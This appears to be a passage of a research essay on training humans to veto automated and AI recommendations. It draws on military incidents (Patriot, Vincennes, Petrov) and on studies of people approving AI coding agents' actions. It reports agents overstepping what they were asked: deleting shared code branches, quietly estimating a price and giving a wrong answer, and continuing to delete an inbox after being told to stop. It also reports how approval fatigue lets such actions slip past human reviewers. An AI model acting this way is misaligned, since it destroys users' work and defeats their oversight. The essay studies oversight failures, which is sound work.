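Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages made no difference. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, even though both people were responsible for watching the instruments. The second person also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more.

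A second automated aid is another possible check. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found that, in simulated air traffic control, giving people a simpler aid alongside a more advanced one could help when only the advanced aid failed, but could do harm when both failed. Two aids that make the same mistakes could therefore be worse than one, because their agreement would look like confirmation.

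### Too many false alarms

Trainers can also expose people to too many failures. People who meet too many false alarms may start to ignore true ones (the cry-wolf effect). According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), designers usually set an alarm to go off on weak evidence because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm, but they do not always realise that the resulting false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system's advice, making the person and machine less effective together. Huegli and colleagues describe the same choice in aids for visual inspection, where a lower threshold finds more targets but also flags more harmless items.

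Wickens and colleagues note that in research on simple alarms, false alarms have caused more trouble than misses. For example, the alerts from the gun detector described earlier are right 15% of the time, so a reviewer who vetoed every alert without looking would be right 85% of the time. On a quiet site, that reviewer could go months without a visible mistake, and a manager who counted only the false alerts stopped would think the reviewer was excellent.

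If most recommendations in training are wrong, trainees could learn to reject everything and still score well on the course. The two successful Berlin experiments used few failures. In one, the aid failed to report two faults in ten during training, and in the other it gave a single early wrong diagnosis. The labels that some Australian cadets stopped trusting altogether were wrong half the time. Nobody has established the best proportion of wrong recommendations, but trainees clearly need to see right ones too.

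### Rare failures and planted test cases

A short course cannot keep people alert for months if the machine they supervise almost never fails. In one experiment, the automation in a flight simulation failed only once in a 30-minute session. People were more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and less likely to notice it if they had other tasks. In another experiment, pilots diagnosed failures more accurately when failures occurred in 75% of trials than when they occurred in 25%, which is still far more often than most overseers will see failures at work.

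Similarly, people who search images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Part of the reason is that they sensibly require stronger evidence before reporting a target. If almost every bag a screener checks is harmless, an unclear shape in one is probably harmless too. Searchers may also give up sooner when they expect to find nothing.

Airport security deals with this by planting test cases. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the item was not real. Screeners therefore see simulated threats regularly and get feedback, and the software records how many they catch. An organisation could do the same with AI recommendations, as long as a test recommendation could never take effect, even if the overseer approved it.

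Planted cases change what people expect, though. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, an overseer who sees 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every ten days. If the employer makes 1 in 50 a planted test, the overseer will see two tests a day, or about 20 for every dangerous recommendation.

The rule for the best threshold gives an idea of the effect, if a hit is a veto of a dangerous recommendation. The table compares an overseer who sets the best threshold for the true rate with one who sets it for the planted rate. It assumes that both have a d' of 3 and that approving a dangerous recommendation is 100 times as bad as vetoing a safe one.

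| | Expects 1 in 1,000 | Expects 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (c) | 0.77 | −0.24 |
| Dangerous recommendations vetoed | 77% | 96% |
| Safe recommendations vetoed | 1.2% | 10% |

With planted tests, the overseer would catch more of the real dangers but also veto about ten safe recommendations a day instead of one. Given the true rate, the tests do more good than harm only if approving a dangerous recommendation is at least about 480 times as bad as vetoing a safe one. That may well be true of a missile strike but not of most commands on a programmer's computer.

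The calculation probably exaggerates the distortion, because people tend to adjust their thresholds less than they should, as the police officers did when a dispatcher's report changed the odds of a gun. The calculation also leaves out the main hope behind planted cases, which is that regular practice and feedback keep people attentive and so raise d'.

Planted cases are much more clearly useful for measurement. In 250 working days, this overseer would see about 25 real dangers, and might never learn about the ones they missed. If the overseer catches 80% of dangers, an estimate from 25 cases would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if every case was discovered. With 500 planted cases, the margin would be about 3.5 points. But the planted cases have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because if they look artificial, the employer will only find out how well people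 recognise tests.

### Unpredictable failures in pilot training

Airline pilots already practise failures in simulators, but regulations require fairly standard scenarios, so pilots often know what is coming. A Dutch experiment tested less predictable practice with 20 airline pilots in a simulated small twin-propeller aircraft. Two groups each flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures. One group knew in advance what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. The other was told only that something would go wrong, and the type, side and timing of the failure varied.

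Pilots in the unpredictable group took longer to identify the problems during practice. All the pilots then faced a surprise flight in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the other group. The unpredictable group also handled the aircraft better and found the events easier to understand, though they did not identify the failures significantly sooner.

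In another surprise in the same experiment, the airspeed indicator showed a speed that fell further and further below the true one. This test is more relevant to a veto, because the pilots had to identify false information. Those with unpredictable practice took 118 seconds on average to do so, and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the Berlin experiments, the clear benefit was limited to the kind of problem people had practised, though it extended to a combination of failures of that kind that they had not seen before.

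Van Leeuwen's master's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Simulating Active Problem Solving in Pilot Training* (2020), applied a similar idea to autopilots. Ten private pilots practised diagnosing autopilot problems without knowing what to expect, and ten practised the same problems with advance notice. The pilots trained without notice then did somewhat better on new problems, and the others did somewhat better on problems they had already seen. Both differences were of medium size (half a standard deviation), but neither was statistically significant. The pattern is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, because a test with ten people in each group has less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

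Unpredictable practice for overseers would mix right recommendations with different kinds of wrong ones, in no fixed order and with no warning that the next one is a test. Trainees might score worse during such a course than during a more predictable one, so scores during training would be a poor way to compare the two.

### Vetoes within seconds

None of these experiments trained people to veto a machine's threat assessments within seconds, and no published trial may have done so. In the Berlin simulation, students needed a few seconds for each reading, and most faults required two to four readings. Experiencing the aid's failures during training made them check more thoroughly, which is of limited use to someone who has time for only one reading.

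Skitka's second study comes closer. It compared different kinds of training, and its gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so students had to decide quickly whether to follow the aid. But the training consisted of explanations rather than practice with wrong instructions, and a gauge that is plainly in or out of the red zone is much easier to read than a blurred object in someone's hand.

Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the aid carried out a repair unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. People spent longer checking that aid than one that only gave advice, possibly because approving early would not start the repair any sooner. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, confirming a diagnosis started the repair at once, and people with the most automated aid accepted diagnoses faster than people with simpler aids. The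 comparison is uncertain because the time pressure differed between conditions, but it suggests that an overseer who has three seconds to decide should gain nothing by answering in one.

A direct trial would randomly assign overseers to practise with a reliable detector or with one that makes several kinds of mistake, and give both groups the same warning. Some weeks later, the overseers would have a few seconds to judge each new alert. Right and wrong alerts would appear in realistic proportions, and some mistakes would be of a kind that neither group had practised. The researchers would then compare the two groups' sensitivity.

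## Accidents and false alerts in systems that are in use

No experiment can reproduce a real war, an organisation's long-standing habits or the knowledge that a mistake will kill someone. Accident inquiries can examine all three, but each covers a single event in which many things went wrong.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software had classified one of them, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It had classified the other, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile.

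The British inquiry into the Tornado is the more detailed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The battery received no answer, and the crew fired.

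The Patriot crew had almost no independent evidence on which to base a veto. A missing IFF reply was already one of the criteria by which Patriot's computer classified something as a missile, so the crew's check for a reply could not confirm the classification. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could see little of the wider air picture.

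The inquiry also criticised the Army's training, which had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Crews had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the specific threats from Iraq. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. The case is fairly good evidence that training mattered, because the inquiry identified both the habit the Army had taught and a better choice the crew could have made. But the crew had also obeyed their rules of engagement, and doctrine and training together were only one of eight contributory factors.

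In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) says the crew had less than ten seconds. The British figure is more convincing, because Hawley gives his shorter figure while discussing time limits for ballistic missiles.

Hawley quotes the US Army's own investigators, who similarly criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the operators' training did not include this information. The Army could therefore have used real errors for failure exposure. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the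 skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

Training for missile attacks also gave crews a poor idea of how rare enemy missiles were compared with friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was about one in every 20,000 sorties, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements.

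The 18% does not show how good the crews were at vetoing, because the published reports don't give the number of friendly aircraft that the software misclassified and the crews spared. The crews vetoed half of the software's errors if it misclassified four friendly aircraft, but 99% if it misclassified 200.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the software. It argues that a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors caused the malfunction, and that a better organisational culture would not have prevented it. That may be right about the malfunction, but by the British inquiry's account, a crew in the habit of waiting could probably still have saved the Tornado after the computer misclassified it.

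The Army was slow to change its training after the accidents. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a 2006 test of new Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003. The unit completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard, and friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still too common during the test. The Army then began revising its training to include more deliberate practice and active thinking.

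A friendly-fire incident in Kuwait in 2026 has again drawn attention to Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but that anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. The investigation was still under way when the article was published, so the article is not good evidence of another Patriot error.

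### What the Vincennes crew saw

The USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin claim that the crew rejected a correct identification. They draw on *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which says that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as civilian.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this. It found that Aegis worked as designed and correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew had to identify the aircraft from such data, and they decided it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* itself explains that Aegis operators can assign identities by hand, and that the automatic option uses labels such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile". The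 case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew misread correct data rather than vetoing a correct recommendation.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. A crew member reported a military transponder code, probably because the equipment was still picking up signals from near the airliner's departure airport. Others believed that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. Investigators suggested that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously made the data fit what they expected ("scenario fulfillment").

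The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. The false report of a military code seems to have had much the same effect as a dispatcher's false report of a gun.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army, which taught Patriot crews to trust the machine, with the Navy, which preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors share the work of identifying an aircraft. They conclude that neither approach prevents every accident. The Navy training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shooting, so it can't show what that crew had learned. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but instructs sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get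 the correct reply. That is a low threshold for shooting, and under a similar rule a crew would have treated the Tornado as an enemy.

### Petrov and the vetoes nobody records

The best-known successful veto took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Just after midnight, a satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the Soviet Union was on alert and feared retaliation because its forces had shot down a civilian airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

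Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Oko soon reported four more missiles. Within minutes, Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

In later interviews, Petrov said he had not been certain. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he did not fully trust the new system. Unlike the Patriot crew, he had evidence that did not come from the machine. He was also an engineer who had worked on the system's operating instructions, and he believed colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. His opinion would support teaching overseers how their machine can fail, but no published inquiry tested it.

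Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, and most successful vetoes probably never become public. If the Patriot crew had waited and the Tornado had landed safely, nobody would have had much reason to investigate the crew's training. Famous cases therefore include too many disasters and only a few dramatic successes. Without the ordinary successes, we can't compare how often differently trained overseers reject wrong recommendations.

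### Why police still came to Kenwood High School

The correct veto of the false gun alert in Baltimore County is well documented because it failed to stop the police. The main facts come from the school system and the state's inspector general for education. The students' lawsuit adds allegations that no court has tested.

Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports an allegation that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image before the school system did and passed it on. If so, one set of human reviewers caught an error that another had missed. The cause of the error is also unclear. According to The Banner, the inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item. A company spokesperson said that lighting and other problems with the image had made the crisp packet look like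 a gun.

Under Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure, only the school system's safety office was supposed to validate an alert and call the police. The school system explained that principals received alerts and cancellations only for their information. The Kenwood principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

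The lawsuit alleges that the principal took a screenshot and sent it to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to other police. A screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels an alert, so anyone who received it would have seen a suspected gun without the reviewers' verdict. The police response went ahead even though ten of the 15 people who received the original notification worked for the police department.

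The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training school executives and police twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the school system retrained all administrators in November 2025, and the police also took part in retraining. The students have asked the court to bar such systems in the county until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

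Retraining might help a principal remember whom to call, but a change to the software might be more reliable. If the software displayed the word "cancelled" across the image, the veto would depend less on people noticing a separate text message. The school system could test both measures by planting alerts and checking whether each cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

### Human review of targets in Gaza and Iran

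Much less is public about how soldiers review targets that AI systems suggest. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied letting a machine identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

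Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. But commanders could have accepted a low level of confidence while reviewers also worked quickly. No official inquiry has published review times, so the 20-second figure remains disputed.

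If the officers described the check accurately, longer training would have helped little unless the check itself changed. Checking whether a target is a man can reveal that the system has mistaken a woman for a man, but not that it has mistaken a male civilian for a fighter. The Israeli personnel who distrusted AI intelligence in an experiment had more information than this check provides, and they were not working through a wartime list of targets.

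In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively. The system combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war with Iran, a 20-person team using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people.

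If the two teams handled similar numbers of targets, staff time per target fell by about 99%. Much of that saving could have come from faster searching and sharing of data, so the figure doesn't show how much less time people spent checking each target. To judge the human review, we would need to know how long people spent on each recommendation, what other evidence they saw and how many they rejected, none of which is public for Iran.

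### How the military trains its users

There is also little public evidence about training for Pentagon users. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little sign that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users' judgement sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected it. A former senior military official suggested that such measures might not be in place because of the rush to deploy the tools. The official also said that pressure to find more targets grows as any conflict goes on.

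The AI company Anthropic also worried that people not trained to evaluate its models' output might use them. A company official told Defense One that Anthropic had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets and could not see how the military was using it. These accounts come from a few people, one of them at a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, and some units may train their users well without publicising it.

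West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and how to work with it responsibly, though it is unclear whether such courses are the reason cadets resisted bad advice in the aircraft experiment. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that armed forces could become better than companies at managing these risks because they have far more control over how their users train and work.

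Training can also teach overseers not to intervene. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer is more reliable and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Pilots still monitor the launch. This kind of training makes sense when tests have shown that people's corrections do more harm than good. Patriot crews, however, learned to trust a system even though tests had already revealed its errors.

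Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that nobody knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat. Hay also thinks the incentives are wrong, since a commander who follows a mistaken AI recommendation can claim to have used the best tool available, while one who wrongly overrides a recommendation may look reckless. Hay wants the Army to put AI into its most realistic exercises, have it fail or give wrong answers, and measure how soldiers respond when they are tired and stressed. In 2004, the Defense Science Board similarly recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

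## Evidence from people who supervise AI agents

Programmers who use AI agents also veto a machine's decisions, often many times a day, and their software can record every approval and rejection. But their lives are not at risk, and the agent usually waits for their answer. Even so, they missed most dangerous actions in the largest test so far, apparently in part because they had stopped looking closely. Use-of-force training mostly addresses other problems, such as fear and haste.

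### How people supervise agents

Programmers can approve or reject an agent's actions one at a time through permission prompts, review a plan before the agent starts, or watch it work and interrupt.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits for their agents in advance and checked the results afterwards, but rarely watched an agent live. When they did catch one going wrong, redirecting it often failed, and one developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

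A wrong action by an agent can look normal. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Because the command was valid, the overseer could recognise the error only by comparing the command with what the user wanted.

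Permission prompts often give users little help in judging what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that the paper examined. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information.

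People who face many approval prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely these practitioners checked an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time available and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from those approvals could treat actions the user had never read as ones the user wanted.

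### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest test of permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text was different. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks an agent's risky actions.

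| | Planted commands rejected |
|---|---|
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Automated check | 89% |

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. People's responses to the planted commands are better evidence because the right answer was known.

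Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. For these people, an automated check would often add review where there is now none.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default for several of its plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people might take more care when a mistake could destroy their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. None of this seems likely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

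The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to plant the command. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so some of the fall may reflect who was still being tested rather than how tired they were.

### Counting the safe actions too

Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the testers or the check rejected in the August study, so these catch rates cannot be compared with the rates of mistaken vetoes. In a different test, described in Anthropic's earlier post, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

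If we count a veto of a dangerous action as a hit, those figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 3.6, so the check was evidently selective in what it blocked. But with only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

We have to guess the testers' rate of mistaken vetoes. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the same as the share of all commands that ordinary users reject, their d' was only about 0.8 and their threshold (c) was about 1.5. A positive c here means they were reluctant to veto.

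Testers may have vetoed fewer dangerous commands over the session because their threshold for vetoing rose or because they became less able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If only the threshold changed, vetoes of safe commands should also have dropped, from about 4% to less than 1%. If testers instead became less able to tell the commands apart, vetoes of safe commands need not have changed. The difference matters for training because someone who could recognise a dangerous command but is no longer reading the prompts may need a rest or a reminder more than further training.

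Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reported both kinds of error. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one example, the user had said an auditor could receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file. The auditor was an allowed recipient, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier.

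Each volunteer saw one of four approval screens. The values of d' and c below follow from the pooled results for each group.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests vetoed | Safe requests vetoed | d' | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
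| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Better information seems to have made people more sensitive and more willing to veto. The difference between the last two screens could easily be due to chance. The extra information also took time to read, and at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

Even with the least informative screen, these volunteers vetoed 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the base rate of unsafe requests probably explains part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers knew their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were trying to code and encountered only one dangerous command.

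### Confident approvals of wrong work

Overseers also approve wrong results when they have more time and are trying to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

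The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a reasonable process can still contain an error such as a wrong price.

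For the third study, the researchers combined the list with a detailed record of the agent's actions. Accuracy was 77.1% with this interface and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting more right answers. With the new interface, people took about 40 seconds less when they caught an error, but they were more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

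In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found similar overconfidence among 36 people who used an agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, where it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, but the pattern suggests that knowing the subject helps more than experience with AI agents.

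In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, much like the Berlin students who looked at the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

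### Has anyone trained agent overseers?

No published study appears to have trained one group of agent overseers, left a similar group untrained and compared their vetoes. In the closest study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions before they started the last three. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. More of their checks were relevant to the task and they recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often.

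This is promising, but every participant received the feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. Participants may also have learned from the results to expect tricks. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". The study does not report whether participants also became more likely to reject correct code. Participants' confidence in their answers to the silent-defect tasks hardly changed.

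Noticing a failure may help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after code that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and different programming tasks appeared in different positions, so the comparison is weak. The result is also somewhat at odds with the Berlin experiment, in which one early wrong diagnosis still seemed to help after 20 correct ones, though the Berlin students could check a diagnosis by reading a few gauges, which is much easier than inventing a test for unfamiliar code.

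Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, propose a "security flight simulator" in which people practise with agents that an attacker has manipulated. In their study of 303 people, over 90% of those who noticed a problem after the more prominent warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers did not test whether they were. Greater caution could lead people to reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, and the participants who had noticed a problem had the least need for training.

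In the same experiment, 50% of participants who got an alert that interrupted the task noticed a problem in a set of search results, compared with 10% of those who saw only a general disclaimer. For a travel itinerary, which takes longer to check, the figures were 15% and 8%. Interrupting people seems to help mainly when they can check the result quickly.

### Comparison with use-of-force training

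Without a direct trial, we have to judge how much of the police and military research applies to agents by comparing the tasks.

| Feature | Officer in a use-of-force simulator | Person supervising an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Hands, objects and movements, mostly in view | Commands, plans and code, whose effects may be hidden |
| Base rate | Often 40% to 65% of scenarios call for lethal force | Dangerous actions are probably rare |
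| Source of time pressure | A suspect who may attack | The overseer's other work and the number of prompts |
| Arousal or boredom | A racing heart | Declining arousal and approval fatigue |
| Feedback | Usually soon after the scenario | Often none unless something breaks |
| Cost of pausing | Possibly the officer's life | Usually a delay |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back a shot | People can undo many actions but not all |

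The tasks differ on every row, though trainers could reduce some of the differences, for example by giving agent overseers quick feedback. Skill at recognising a weapon in a suspect's hand should not transfer to reviewing code, because the two tasks involve different visual cues. The training method might transfer, since programmers could also practise on real examples and be corrected immediately after each answer.

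Overseers of AI agents need to judge whether an action can be undone, a skill that officers have little reason to practise. Suppose a needless veto wastes one minute of an overseer's time. If a wrong edit to a file takes five minutes to undo, the rule for weighing errors justifies a veto only when the edit has at least a 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, chance of being wrong. If a wrong deletion would destroy 1,000 hours of work, a chance of about 1 in 60,000 is enough to justify a veto. Overseers should therefore approve many edits and save their attention for the few actions they can't undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make reversibility clearer, which would help overseers identify those actions.

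The risk an overseer takes by pausing depends on whether the agent actually waits. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that users may get control back only after an action with serious consequences has begun or finished. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and kept going after being told to stop. In such a case the overseer, like an officer, has only seconds to act and needs to know how to shut the agent down.

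### Methods that could carry over

Practice with planted failures is the best candidate because it addresses both rare errors and missing feedback. Anthropic's experiment also showed a safe way to plant them, by changing only the text of a prompt. A training tool would then tell the user that the failure had been a test.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planted errors of this kind, which they call canaries. An employer could respond to a missed canary with a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the idea, and frequent tests could distort what people expect, as in airport screening. If the effect of noticing a failure does fade after one correct task, occasional tests might also have little effect between tests.

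The Chicago police course, which taught officers to look for more than one explanation, could also be adapted for people who supervise AI agents. The people who accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable had settled on the first explanation that fitted. A similar course for programmers could ask them to name one way a command might go beyond the request, or one requirement the tests left out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found a defect.

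Asking for this before every approval would be tiresome, and people would probably start typing anything to get through it. It seems better suited to plans, finished work and the few commands that can't be undone. The Chicago results come from officers judging people, so it is unknown whether the habit helps with code.

Breathing exercises probably wouldn't help overseers who work at a desk, because they are rarely too frightened to think clearly. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* became less aroused as the session went on, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the defects they fixed from those they missed. Calming such people further could make them less alert.

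Gaze control has little to offer, for similar reasons. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and found no reliable pattern that marked successful checking. Time spent was a much better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. A programmer needs to know which part of a command names the files it will delete, but this comes from knowing the command, and a police trainer's advice to watch the hands does not teach it.

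Permission prompts also don't require a response within milliseconds, so people don't need to practice stopping that quickly to answer them. People who watch an agent live would benefit more from rehearsing the real emergency stop, including what to do if the agent ignores a typed instruction.

### The case for redesigning the task

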